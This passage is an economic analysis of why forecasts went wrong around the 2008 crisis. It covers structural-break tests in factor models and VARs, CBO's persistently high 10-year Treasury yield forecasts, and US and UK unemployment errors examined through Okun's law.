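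A choice of scale cannot hide a change in proportions. Suppose a typical movement in a model's only factor used to raise output by 1 and lower unemployment by 0.5. If the effects become 2 and −1, the factor may simply be more volatile. If they become 2 and −1.5, no rescaling of the factor can reproduce both, so at least one loading must have changed. *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data* (2023) bases formal tests on this distinction by dividing the new loadings into two parts:

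new loadings = old loadings × *Z* + *W*

*Z* captures a change that all the series share, which the method attributes to the variance of the factors. *W* captures the remaining change, which is in the loadings. In the example, *Z* is 2 and *W* is zero when the effects double, but *W* is not zero when the proportions change.

Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues (2016), in *Have Standard VARs Remained Stable Since the Crisis?*, avoided the problem by using VARs, which have no unobserved factors to scale. Their main model had four variables: output growth, unemployment, core inflation (which excludes food and energy) and the federal funds rate. The data covered 1985 to mid-2015. They estimated one version without a break and many others, each with a break at a particular date. They started by treating all the versions as equally likely, then used the data to update those probabilities. The version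 without a break ended with a probability of 1 percent or less. In the basic specification, a break in the second or third quarter of 2008 had a probability of 97 percent.

A few very large shocks could mislead such a test, so they repeated it with shocks drawn from a fat-tailed t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The probability of a break in 2008 was still 82 percent, and most of the remaining probability was on 2007. They also estimated a model in which the coefficients and the size of the shocks could change at different times. The estimated dates were the end of 2008 for the change in coefficients and early 2013 for the change in the size of the shocks.

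In a third test, Aastveit and colleagues estimated the VAR on data to mid-2008 and gave it the actual path of output through mid-2015. Inflation and the funds rate stayed mostly within the forecast bands, but unemployment first rose more and later fell faster than the model predicted. Stock and Watson's imaginary forecaster had an easier task because the six factors were averages of many series, including a large number on employment, and so already contained information about the labour market that output alone did not provide.

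The VAR evidence is harder to interpret because the federal funds rate reached its floor within months of the estimated break. A linear model that includes the rate would need new coefficients after that date even if households and employers behaved as before. Aastveit and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from changes in the labour market.

### Do the findings conflict?

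| Study | Data | What the tests allow to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Watson | 200 quarterly series, 1959–2011 | Loadings, number of factors, size of shocks | Much larger shocks, few changed loadings |
| Cheng and colleagues | 102 monthly series, 1985–2013 | Loadings and number of factors | Changed loadings, perhaps a new financial factor |
| Aastveit and colleagues | 4 quarterly series in the main model, 1985–2015 | All VAR coefficients, size of shocks | Changed coefficients from about 2008 |

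The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both factor studies partly describe the same wider swings, but in different units. They also use different standards of proof. Stock and Watson tested the series one at a time with 15 quarters of new data, so they could easily have missed moderate changes. Cheng and colleagues judged all the series together, which makes it easier to find a change that affects many of them. The studies still conflict on whether the series kept their old proportions to one another. The evidence that some of these proportions changed is fairly strong for interest rates, credit and unemployment, and weaker for the rest of the economy.

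None of these tests isolates a location shift. Both factor studies first subtracted a moving average from every series, which would have removed much of any lasting shift in a series' average before the tests were run. Stock and Watson's moving average covered roughly 30 quarters on each side of a date, and Cheng and colleagues' covered about 70 months. The VAR test allows the intercepts and all the slopes to change together, so a positive result does not show which of them changed.

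William Brainard raised a related problem in the discussion of Stock and Watson's paper. Housing starts fell rapidly from 2005 and stayed low, and he pointed out that a moving average would count much of this collapse as a lower trend. The measured size of the shock therefore depends on how the researcher defines the trend.

The trends that Stock and Watson removed are evidence of changing averages. They estimate that trend output growth fell from 3.7 percent a year in 1965 to 2.5 percent in 2005, and trend employment growth from 2.4 to 0.9 percent. They attribute the decline mainly to an ageing workforce and to women's participation levelling off after a long rise. They also attribute nearly all of the slow recovery in output after 2009 to this decline in trend growth. This is a gradual location shift that began decades before the crisis. A model that kept a single average growth rate for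 1959 to 2007 would have forecast too strong a recovery, even if the economy responded normally to the crisis.

Stock and Watson's paper is therefore an argument against a sudden break in 2008, but it also helps explain why growth forecasts could be too high for years afterwards. Sims cautioned that the moving average used to estimate the trend at each date includes data from later years, so the crisis itself could have lowered the estimated trend for the years just before it.

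### Timing a crisis and judging its depth

If 2008 was mainly a shock, it may seem unfair to blame forecasters for missing it. The economist David Andolfatto argued this in a reply to Potter's review. In his view, economists can predict that crises will happen and forecast how events will develop once one has begun, but they cannot be expected to say when one will start, just as nobody can say when Vesuvius will next erupt.

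Potter agreed that the exact timing of a recession is hard to predict but did not accept that forecasters had otherwise done well. Output shrank by about 5 percent over the worst four quarters. Few economists at government agencies and large banks expected a recession that deep, even when they assumed that there would be one. The New York Fed's staff did not put the chance of such a deep recession above 15 percent until the autumn of 2008, after Lehman had failed.

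Better use of the available evidence could have raised the estimated chance of a recession as deep as the actual one. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as share prices had in countries that suffered depressions. When the bank's staff took this into account, their estimate rose to about 50 percent.

Sims's VAR supports Potter's side too. Its coefficients were estimated before the crisis. Given data up to September 2008, the model underestimated the fall in output and employment by much less when it included the interest rate on dollar deposits between banks in London. The old relationships were still useful to a forecaster who included the right interest rate, but Sims chose that rate with hindsight. Stock and Watson's well-known 2002 forecasting study included several gaps between interest rates, but not the one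 involving this rate. Sims expects the useful measures of financial stress to keep changing as institutions and regulations change.

Potter's own remedy depends less on finding the right variable. He thinks the staff should not have waited for convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, because a fall in prices could do so much damage. US regulators took this approach in 2009, when they tested whether large banks had enough capital to keep lending through a longer and deeper recession than most forecasters expected.

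## Bond yields: why forecasts stayed too high

Forecasts of the yield on 10-year Treasury notes were too high by moderate amounts year after year, starting well before the 2008 crisis. A very large shock is therefore a poor explanation for these errors, though it can explain why forecasters missed the 2008 recession.

### The record since 1984

CBO's 2023 review covers two-year forecasts of this yield made from 1984 to 2021 and five-year forecasts made from 1984 to 2018. It compares CBO's forecasts to those the Administration publishes with the president's budget and to the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The errors are in percentage points and are for the average yield over each two-year or five-year period.

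| | CBO | Blue Chip | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, two years | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Root mean squared error, two years | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average error, five years | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Root mean squared error, five years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The steady overshoot makes up about a quarter of the mean squared error in CBO's two-year forecasts and a little over half in its five-year forecasts. An outdated mean would produce this pattern, because forecasts get closer to the mean as the horizon lengthens. The Administration's forecasts were slightly less accurate than CBO's. Their average error was closer to zero because large errors in both directions partly cancelled out.

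CBO's rule of assuming that current tax and spending laws will continue is unlikely to be the main cause, because Blue Chip forecasters can assume whatever laws they expect and their forecasts were also too high. Inflation was not the main cause either. CBO's five-year forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate were 1.2 percentage points too high on average, and still 0.9 points too high after adjusting for inflation.

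The five-year forecasts overlap, so 35 of them cover fewer than eight separate periods and provide less evidence for these averages than 35 independent forecasts would. In the early years, the forecasts were for the yield on top-rated corporate bonds instead of Treasury notes.

### The forecast of August 2010

By August 2010, the 10-year Treasury yield had been falling since April. CBO (2010) lowered its forecasts for 2010 and 2011 but raised those for later years, expecting 5.9 percent for 2015 to 2020. The outcomes below are averages from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*.

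| Period | January 2010 forecast | August 2010 forecast | Outcome | Error of August forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 2011 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 2012–14 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2015–20 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The pandemic pushed the yield below 1 percent in 2020, but without that year the last error would still be 3.6 points.

CBO was lowering its near-term forecasts at the time. Its forecast of the three-month bill rate for 2011 fell from 1.8 percent in March 2009 to 1.7 that August, 0.7 in January 2010 and 0.2 in August 2010 (Barr 2010, *CBO ignores Treasury rally*). Barr also noted that the 10-year yield had not reached 4.7 percent, CBO's forecast for 2012 to 2014, since the autumn of 2007.

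The yield averaged 3.2 percent in 2010. CBO predicted that it would rise by 2.7 points, but it fell by 1.2 points, making the error 3.9 points. A no-change forecast would have been wrong by only 1.2 points, so about 70 percent of CBO's error came from predicting a rise that did not happen.

### Return to an outdated mean

An equilibrium-correction model with an old mean would have predicted such a rise. The yield averaged 5.6 percent from 1990 to 2009, between CBO's January and August forecasts for 2015 to 2020. It averaged 4.5 percent from 2000 to 2009 alone.

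CBO's background paper on its August 2007 forecast describes how it estimated the natural rate of interest, which is roughly the inflation-adjusted rate at which an economy neither overheats nor slackens, and used it to project the 10-year yield. The match therefore does not show that CBO simply took an average. But such an estimate can go out of date just as an average can, if it relies on decades when rates were higher.

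CBO's forecast also followed a different path from a simple autoregression, which closes the gap to its mean fastest at the start. With a mean of 5.9 percent and a persistence of 0.8, an autoregression would have risen from 3.4 percent in 2010 to 3.9 percent in 2011. CBO forecast 3.5 percent for 2011 because it expected a weak recovery to keep rates low for a while, but the level it expected rates to reach eventually was outdated.

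Later forecasts were also too high, though they started from a lower yield. In January 2015, when the yield was about 1.8 percent, CBO expected 3.0 percent for that year and 4.6 percent from 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Where are US interest rates headed?* (2015). The yield averaged 2.1 percent in 2015. A year later, CBO forecast 2.8 percent for 2016, then cut this to 1.8 percent in August, according to *Interest Rates Drive Changes in CBO's Latest Outlook* (2016) by CRFB, a budget watchdog group. The actual yield for 2016 was 1.8 percent.

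CBO had lowered its long-run figure for the bond yield from 5.9 to 4.6 percent in less than five years, but too slowly to keep up with the fall in the actual yield.

### Learning slowly about a falling rate

It may seem careless to keep revising a forecast too little in the same direction. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022), in *Learning About the Long Run*, argue that careful forecasters could have done it. They studied the three-month Treasury bill rate, using the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey by the Philadelphia Fed, from 1981 to 2019. Their model splits the rate into a part that lasts and a part that fades:

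rate(t) = μ(t) + x(t)

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + permanent shock

x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + temporary shock

forecast for *h* quarters ahead = μ(t) + ρ^h × x(t)

The forecast still returns to a mean, but that mean changes over time. The forecaster sees only the total rate, so after every surprise they must judge how much of it will last and how common lasting changes are in general. How common they are depends on γ, the share of the variance of new shocks that comes from the permanent part of the rate. A forecaster who starts with too low a γ will keep expecting rates to return to their earlier level.

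Farmer and colleagues give their imaginary forecasters a range of initial beliefs in 1951, centred on a ρ of 0.76 per quarter and a γ of 0.09. The forecasters then update these beliefs by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to values that better fit the data so far.

If a forecaster treats those two central values as exactly right and the bill rate falls by one point more than expected, the best estimate is that 0.29 points of the fall are permanent. The forecast for a year ahead comes down by only 0.53 points, so if the whole fall lasts, it will be almost half a point too high. By the end of the sample, after forecasters had been learning for more than half a century, the estimated ρ had risen to about 0.9, and γ had been between 0.1 and 0.2 for most of the period. With ρ at 0.9 and γ at 0.15, the same surprise lowers the forecast by 0.79 points.

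Forecasters learn slowly because quarterly movements contain little information about the long run. A few decades of data may include only one or two large swings in the permanent part, and different pairs of values for ρ and γ fit the short-term movements about equally well. When Farmer and colleagues simulated data from a known version of the model, forecasters whose initial beliefs were wrong were still far from the truth after 70 years.

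The model reproduces much of the bias in the survey. One quarter ahead, the survey's forecasts were too high by 0.18 points on average and the model's by 0.15. Four quarters ahead, they were too high by 0.70 and 0.51 points. Like the survey's forecasts, the model's react too little to news, and each error tends to have the same sign as the one before. The model's root mean squared errors were about 4 percent smaller than the survey's.

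Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced the survey's errors, so this fit shows that reasonable people could have made those errors but does not show that learning caused them. The initial beliefs do allow for a wide range of possibilities, though, and widening them further changes the root mean squared error by less than 1 percent. They are also plausible for the period, because before 1951 the United States had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard, and most changes in interest rates had been short-lived.

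The theory that forecasters underestimate lasting changes also predicts that their forecasts will be too low when rates trend upwards and too high when rates trend downwards. Reliance on an old, high mean would not explain both errors. In the model, the real-time estimate of the long-run rate is below the hindsight estimate until the early 1980s and above it for most of the time since.

Farmer and colleagues connect bill rates with 10-year yields by assuming that a long-term yield equals the average short-term rate investors expect, plus a constant premium. When they add one break in beliefs, in 1990, the model follows the gap between 10-year and three-month yields quite closely over about 50 years. So the same slow learning could affect both investors and forecasters.

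Learning explains only part of the error in CBO's August 2010 forecast. Farmer and colleagues say that survey forecasters expected yields to return to roughly their average over the last business cycle. The 10-year yield averaged 4.5 percent from 2001 to 2007, so a forecast of that average would have been about 2.5 percentage points too high for 2015 to 2020. CBO's forecast of 5.9 percent reflected a higher average from an earlier period.

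### Zero rates, guidance and bond purchases

The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero until late 2015, much longer than CBO had expected in 2010. The zero lower bound, the floor below which the Federal Reserve did not cut this rate, kept short-term rates higher than it might otherwise have set them. The bound also made forecasts lopsided, because the rate could rise from the floor but not fall. If the rate is zero and has an equal chance of staying there or rising to 2 percent, the average forecast is 1 percent. Each year that the rate stays at zero, that forecast is 1 percentage point too high, even if the odds were right.

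The long stay of short-term rates near zero explains only part of the error in forecasts of the 10-year yield. In August 2010 CBO expected the three-month bill rate to average 2.8 percent in 2012 to 2014 and 4.9 percent in 2015 to 2020. An investor at the start of 2012 who shared that forecast, but knew that the rate would stay near zero through 2015, would have lowered the expected ten-year average by (3 × 2.8 + 4.9) ÷ 10, or about 1.3 points. That is less than half of the error in CBO's forecast of the 10-year yield for 2012, which was 2.9 points too high. By the start of 2015, with only one year at zero left, the same calculation gives half a point, yet the errors were larger than before. Investors must also have expected rates to stay low long after the Federal Reserve began to raise them, which again means that they expected a lower long-run rate.

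Forward guidance, the Federal Reserve's statements about its future rates, seems to have helped forecasters with short-term rates. From 2012 to 2015 the Fed said it would keep its rate at 0.25 percent for several years. According to Farmer and colleagues, the survey forecasts reflected this, while their model, which had no information about the guidance, kept predicting increases. The guidance did not similarly help CBO's long-run forecasts of the 10-year yield. In January 2015, CBO still forecast that the yield would rise to 4.6 percent.

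Bond purchases affect yields mainly through the premium investors demand for holding long-term debt. When the Federal Reserve buys this debt, private investors have less of it to hold and may accept a lower yield. CBO made its August 2010 forecast before the second round of purchases, so some of the error probably came from policy it could not have known about.

The 2018 yield suggests that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases explain only part of the forecast error. The 10-year yield averaged 2.9 percent that year, 3 percentage points below the 2010 forecast, even though the Federal Reserve was by then raising interest rates. It still held a large stock of bonds, but its purchases could account for the whole error only if they were still lowering the yield by 3 points, long after most of them had taken place.

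A lower premium may help explain the 10-year yield in 2025. In 2010 CBO had expected the yield to be one point above the bill rate in the long run. By 2025 the bill rate was back up to 4.1 percent, but the 10-year yield was 4.3 percent, only 0.2 points higher, according to CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). CBO describes the premium as low in recent years. Investors who expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates would also have accepted a narrow gap, so the 0.8-point shortfall cannot all be attributed to bond purchases.

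### How much of the error came from the crisis?

CBO finds that all the forecasters it reviewed had tended to overestimate interest rates by sizeable amounts since the early 2000s, so a single break in 2008 cannot by itself explain the bias. It attributes the decline in rates before the pandemic to lower inflation, an ageing population, greater income inequality, slower growth and more saving in emerging economies, none of which began with the crisis.

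FRED data support this view. The 10-year yield averaged 10.6 percent in the 1980s, 6.7 in the 1990s, 4.5 in the 2000s and 2.4 in the 2010s. The last two declines were almost the same size, 2.2 and 2.1 percentage points, so the fall did not speed up after the crisis.

A no-change forecast gives a more direct test because it has no long-run mean to go out of date. Suppose a forecaster had predicted each year that the yield would stay at the previous year's average for the next five years. The forecasts made from 1984 to 2003, whose outcomes were all known before 2008, would have been too high by an average of 1.0 point, or 0.7 points without the first three, when yields were falling fastest. The forecasts made from 2004 to 2018 would have been too high by an average of only 0.4 points.

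The average over all 35 years is 0.7 points, not far below CBO's 0.9. A forecaster who started from the latest yield instead of the previous year's average would probably have done a little better. Even so, much of CBO's average bias seems to have come from missing a long decline, while most of the error in the August 2010 forecast came from predicting a rise.

Several simple forecasts for 2015 to 2020 help to separate what was already out of date before the crisis from what changed later.

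| Basis of the forecast | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, August 2010 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Average yield, 1990–2009 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Average yield, 2003–07 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| No change from 2010 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Straight line through the yields of 1990 and 2007 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

CBO's forecast was 3.9 points too high. A forecaster in 2010 who expected yields to return to their level just before the crisis would have been 2.4 points too high. The other 1.5 points of CBO's error came from expecting a level that yields had already fallen below before the crisis. The crisis and its consequences can therefore explain at most about 2.4 points of the error. The long decline in yields could explain much or all of that too, since a line drawn through two pre-crisis years comes within 0.2 points of the outcome.

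However, the line was chosen with hindsight. A line starting from the 1981 peak would have predicted 0.9 percent for the same period, and the line from 1990 would have predicted 0.5 percent for 2025, when the yield was 4.3 percent.

The crisis may have mattered most by preventing the usual recovery in yields. The yield fell by 2.0 percentage points between 2000 and 2003, more than the 1.4 points it lost between 2007 and 2009. It recovered to 4.8 percent by 2006, but after 2009 it kept falling, to 1.8 percent in 2012. A forecaster who relied on earlier recoveries would have expected at least some increase.

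### Forecasts after yields rose

By early 2021 CBO had lowered its long-run forecasts. According to the House Budget Committee (2026), CBO expected a 10-year yield of 2.5 percent in 2026, close to the 2.2 percent average of the previous ten years. Consumer prices then rose by 8 percent in 2022, while forecasters had expected roughly 2 percent. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates more than forecasters had expected, and the 10-year yield averaged 3.0 percent in 2022 and 4.0 percent in 2023.

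The forecasts went from too high to too low, which is consistent with forecasters learning slowly about a lasting rise in yields. But the highest inflation in 40 years was also a very large shock, and a few years of higher yields cannot show whether the long-run rate has moved. A forecast's accuracy also depends on the year used to judge it. The January 2015 forecast of 4.6 percent was 3.7 points too high for 2020 but only 0.3 points too high for 2025.

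CBO's forecast in early 2023 shows the risk of correcting for an old bias. CBO expected the yield to average 3.9 percent over two years. It accounted for the bias in its past forecasts when calculating the margin of error, 0.6 points on either side, but did not lower the forecast itself. The yield averaged 4.1 percent, 0.2 points above the forecast. If CBO had subtracted its average past error of 0.4 points, the forecast would have been 0.6 points too low.

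CBO's January 2025 forecast was also slightly low. It put the yield at 4.1 percent for 2025 and 3.9 percent for each of the following three years, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* (2025). The yield averaged 4.3 percent in 2025. In September CBO still expected it to fall to 3.9 percent by 2028.

By February 2026, CBO no longer forecast that decline. It projected yields of 4.1 percent for 2026, 4.3 percent for 2027 to 2030 and 4.4 percent for 2031 to 2036. It expected the premium on long-term bonds to recover. It also expected rates to stay above their average of the past decade because federal debt would be larger and productivity would grow faster, according to *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026).

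CBO's 2026 projection is close to a no-change forecast. A forecast based on the past average, the method that failed in 2010, would have predicted a large fall, because the yield averaged 2.9 percent over the 20 years to 2025. CBO's projection would still be 1.7 points too high in the 2030s if yields went back to their 2016–25 average of 2.7 percent. But in mid-July 2026 the yield was 4.58 percent, according to Bankrate's *Ten-Year Treasury Constant Maturity*. That was almost half a point above CBO's forecast for the year, though within the range to which CBO gave a two-thirds chance.

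## Unemployment: why the errors changed sign

Forecasters overestimated bond yields for decades, but their errors on US unemployment changed direction within a few years. In 2008 and 2009 unemployment rose well above the forecasts, and from about 2011 it fell faster than forecasters expected. A model whose forecasts always return to a pre-crisis average of about 5 percent could produce the first error but not the second, because it tends to predict too fast a recovery. The relationship between unemployment and output helps explain both errors.

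### Okun's law

Most large forecasting models rely on a regularity that the economist Arthur Okun described in 1962. When output falls 2 percent below its trend, unemployment rises by about 1 percentage point:

change in unemployment = −0.5 × (output growth − trend growth)

Trend growth matters because productivity and the workforce normally increase. If output stays flat, more people are available for work and fewer are needed. *Okun's Law and the Unemployment Surprise of 2009* (Daly and Hobijn, 2010) applies this to the United States, where output was almost flat in 2009 while its trend rose by 3 percent. Unemployment should have risen by 1.5 points, but it rose by 3.

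A forecaster who uses this rule can go wrong by misjudging output, or because unemployment responds unusually to output. The Atlanta Fed's *Unemployment rate* (2009) quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who in July 2009 worked out how much each had contributed to his own error. Output had fallen 1.2 percent more than expected, which should have added 0.5 or 0.6 points to unemployment. Unemployment had risen 1.5 points more than expected, so the unexpected fall in output explained little more than a third of the error.

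DeLong concluded that Okun's law was broken, but Ball, Leigh and Loungani (2016) disagree in *Okun's Law*. Using data for the United States since 1948 and twenty advanced economies since 1980, they found that the relationship between output and unemployment was strong and fairly stable over time in most countries. They call reports of its breakdown flawed or exaggerated. They also found that the size of unemployment's response to output differs a good deal between countries, so the two-to-one rule is a US figure.

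### The US record

Several times a year, the Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' projections of fourth-quarter unemployment for each of the next few years. The ranges below leave out the most extreme projections. They come from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008) and its later editions, except those from June and November 2011, which come from reprints in ForexLive (2011).

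| Projection made | For the end of | Range | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 2009 | 5.0 to 5.3 | 9.9 | −4.9 to −4.6 |
| October 2008 | 2009 | 7.1 to 7.6 | 9.9 | −2.8 to −2.3 |
| January 2009 | 2009 | 8.5 to 8.8 | 9.9 | −1.4 to −1.1 |
| January 2009 | 2011 | 6.7 to 7.5 | 8.7 | −2.0 to −1.2 |
| January 2011 | 2011 | 8.8 to 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| June 2011 | 2013 | 7.0 to 7.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 to 0.5 |
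| November 2011 | 2013 | 7.8 to 8.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| January 2012 | 2014 | 6.7 to 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 to 1.9 |

The outcomes up to 2011 are from the Federal Reserve (2012). The 2014 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose counts of the unemployed and the labour force also imply the 2013 rate of 7.0 percent.

Other forecasters made the same early mistake, including the New York Fed's staff with their 4.4-point error. The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting Unemployment in Real Time during the Great Recession* compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Board's staff and two statistical models that use data on people finding and losing jobs. In the third quarter of 2008, none of the four forecast unemployment above 6 percent. That December, after Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, the Board's staff expected a peak of 8.2 percent, according to Equitable Growth's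 *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic*. In January 2009, CBO was more pessimistic than private forecasters but forecast only 9.0 percent for 2010 without a stimulus, according to Brookings' *Faulty Economic Forecasts or Faulty Policy Evaluation*. The incoming Obama administration's projection from the same month was also too low.

By mid-2009 the four forecasts had diverged. The professional forecasters were roughly right. One of the statistical models pulls unemployment back towards a long-run trend, and its forecasts were still too low. The other, a VAR with little information about the long run, extrapolated the recent rise and predicted more than 13 percent by mid-2011, when the actual rate was about 9. So a weaker pull towards an old average would have helped with bond yields, but it did not prevent errors in forecasting unemployment.

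The errors in the Federal Reserve's unemployment projections changed sign in 2011. According to *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors*, by the former Fed policymaker Narayana Kocherlakota, the median policymaker in late 2009 expected unemployment of about 8 percent in two years, which was 0.7 percentage points too low. In late 2010 the median policymaker expected about 7 percent in three years, which was almost exactly right. The projections of November 2011 and January 2012 were much too high.

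Between June and November 2011, policymakers cut their growth projections for 2011 to 2013 by a total of about 2.5 percentage points and raised projected unemployment for the end of 2013 by about 0.75 points. Growth turned out slightly weaker than even the reduced projections, but the higher unemployment that should have accompanied it did not appear.

At the Kansas City Fed, Kahn and Palmer (2016) studied the same projections in *Monetary Policy at the Zero Lower Bound*. According to Investment Wiki's summary of the full study, the unemployment projections were too optimistic in the recession and early recovery, then too pessimistic as the recovery gained strength.

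### Output errors and a changed response

Okun's law gives a rough way to divide these errors. If output growth is 2 percentage points below forecast, unemployment should be 1 point above forecast. The rest of the error reflects a change in how unemployment responds to growth. The table uses the midpoint of each range and policymakers' growth forecasts for the same period.

| Projection | Error | Due to output | Due to the response |
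|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008, for the end of 2009 | −4.8 | −3.9 | −0.8 |
| January 2009, for the end of 2009 | −1.3 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| January 2012, for the end of 2014 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

(The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

In January 2008 policymakers expected output to grow by about 4 percent over two years, but it shrank by almost 4 percent. That mistake accounts for most of the first unemployment error, which even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of Okun's law would have made.

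By January 2009 policymakers knew the economy was in a recession. Output did slightly better that year than they had forecast, yet unemployment ended more than a percentage point above the projection. Daly and Hobijn examined the components of output and found that output per hour was the unusual one. It grew so fast that employers could keep production steady with far fewer workers. Hours per worker had fallen about as much as usual. People had been slow to leave the labour force in the first year of the recession, which raised unemployment a little, but by 2009 they were leaving quickly.

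Later data weakened this explanation. In the first official estimate, output at the end of 2008 was only 0.2 percent lower than a year earlier. By 2015 that had been revised to 2.7 percent lower, according to the Cleveland Fed. Under Okun's law, the additional 2.5-point fall in output would raise unemployment by 1.25 points. Much of that rise could have come in 2009, because firms usually cut hours before they cut jobs. The apparent change in unemployment's response to output that year may therefore have been largely a delayed reaction to the fall missing from the first estimate.

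*Interpreting Deviations from Okun's Law* (Daly, Fernald and colleagues, 2014) plots output growth against the change in unemployment and finds that US recessions trace a loop around the average line because output moves before unemployment. With revised data, the loop after 2007 looks much like the one after 1973, and productivity growth in the 2007–09 recession looks ordinary.

The Cleveland Fed, however, found that the revisions deepened the peak-to-trough fall in output only from 3.7 to 4.2 percent, which accounts for a quarter of a percentage point of unemployment. It still considers the rise in unemployment unusually large. The revisions therefore better explain why forecasters in late 2008 thought the recession was mild than why unemployment eventually rose so high.

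The unemployment errors during the recovery are harder to attribute to errors in forecasting output. Growth fell short of the Federal Reserve's forecasts in four of the five years from 2010 to 2014, according to figures in Institutional Investor's *For the Federal Reserve, the Economic Glass Is Half Full*. In January 2012 policymakers projected total growth of about 9 percent over three years, but actual growth was about 7 percent. That shortfall should have left unemployment about a point higher than they projected. It was instead 1.5 points lower, which leaves 2.5 points to be explained by the changed response of unemployment to output.

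Kahn and Palmer point out that each policymaker's projection assumes whatever monetary policy that person thinks appropriate, so a different policy could have contributed to the error. In September 2012, after the projection, the Federal Reserve tied further bond purchases to improvement in the labour market, and it then kept its main rate near zero until December 2015. Looser policy than expected may well have reduced unemployment, but it would normally do so by raising output, and output was lower than forecast.

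Slower trend growth is a better explanation, and Daly and colleagues attribute much of the weak growth in these years to it. Suppose a forecaster believes the trend is 2.5 percent a year when it is really 1.8. If the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year, the forecaster expects unemployment to stay the same, but it falls by 0.35 points a year. After three years the unemployment forecast is about a point too high. The two trend rates are close to Federal Reserve policymakers' estimates of long-run growth, which were 2.3 to 2.6 percent in January 2012 and, according to Investment Wiki, 1.8 percent in June 2023, though the later estimate may not describe the trend in 2012.

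This is a location shift, and it affects the output and unemployment forecasts differently. A forecaster who overestimates actual growth and trend growth by the same amount will get output wrong every year but unemployment right, because the two errors cancel in Okun's equation. They may have roughly cancelled in the January 2012 projection, which would leave about 1.5 points of unexpected improvement still to explain.

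### People who stop looking for work

The official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, as a share of everyone working or looking. In a labour force of 100 people with 10 unemployed, the rate is 10 percent. If two of the ten give up looking, the rate falls to 8 out of 98, or 8.2 percent, although nobody has found a job. A forecaster who predicts employment perfectly but expects those two people to keep looking will forecast an unemployment rate 1.8 percentage points too high.

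The US recovery shows signs of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the share of the population in work fell slightly in 2013, when unemployment also fell. Both could happen only if a larger share of people were neither working nor looking for work.

In 2014, by contrast, unemployment fell by about 1.3 points and the share of the population in work rose by 0.7 points. With about 63 percent of adults in the labour force and no change in participation, a fall of that size would have raised the share in work by 0.8 points. Nearly all of the fall therefore came from people finding jobs. Falling participation helps explain why the projections became too high, but it can't account for the whole error in the projection for the end of 2014.

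The fall in participation also overlaps with slower trend growth, because retirements slow the growth of both the labour force and potential output. Adding the two effects together would count some of the same people twice. The reason people left the labour force matters to a forecaster, because discouraged workers may return when jobs are plentiful, but most retired workers won't.

### The United Kingdom

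In Europe, the surprise was the opposite, with unemployment rising less than expected in the same recession. US unemployment nearly doubled, but it rose much less in the United Kingdom and barely changed in Germany, even though output fell further in both (Daly, Fernald and colleagues, *Labor Markets in the Global Financial Crisis*, 2013).

UK output fell by about 6 percent in 2008 and 2009, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. Castle and colleagues note that in the recession of 1991–92, output fell by just 2 percent while unemployment rose from 7 to 10 percent. At that rate, unemployment would have risen by 9 percentage points in the later recession.

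Castle and colleagues estimated two small models of UK unemployment on data from 1990 to 2008. The model based on output growth predicted a large rise in unemployment that did not happen. The other used the real long-term interest rate minus output growth, and its forecasts were much closer. They show the comparison only in two charts, so the size of the improvement can only be judged by eye.

In their estimates, unemployment settles in the long run at about 5 percent plus the gap between the real interest rate and growth, so a lower interest rate can offset the effect of slower growth. Suppose growth falls from 2 percent to −4 percent while the real interest rate falls from 2 percent to −1 percent. The gap widens from zero to 3 points, and unemployment heads towards 8 percent. If the interest rate had stayed at 2 percent, the gap would have been 6 points and unemployment would have headed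 towards 11 percent. A model based on growth alone would give the same forecast in both cases.

In a longer test, they also estimated a VAR containing unemployment and the same interest-rate gap on annual data from 1865 to 2008. They used it to forecast each year from 2009 to 2014 one year ahead.

| Forecast | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| VAR with terms for past breaks | 0.09 | 0.79 |
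| VAR with intercept correction | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| No change | −0.08 | 1.00 |

Intercept correction made the VAR's unemployment forecasts worse, most clearly in 2010. Castle and colleagues saw no location shift in unemployment during these years, so the correction only carried one year's forecast error into the next year's forecast. The terms for past breaks improved the VAR's unemployment forecasts, although they had made its forecasts of output growth worse.

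Six forecasts are very few for ranking methods. The squared errors add up to 4.9 for the plain VAR and 7.3 for the corrected one. A single miss of about 1.6 points by the corrected VAR, in a year when the plain VAR was exactly right, would produce that difference. The plain VAR's advantage over the no-change forecast is even smaller. Castle and colleagues call their results specific to the sample, and also tested two earlier periods in which unemployment did shift. The no-change forecast was among the best from 1944 to 1949, and a VAR with intercept correction was among the best from 1975 to 1980.

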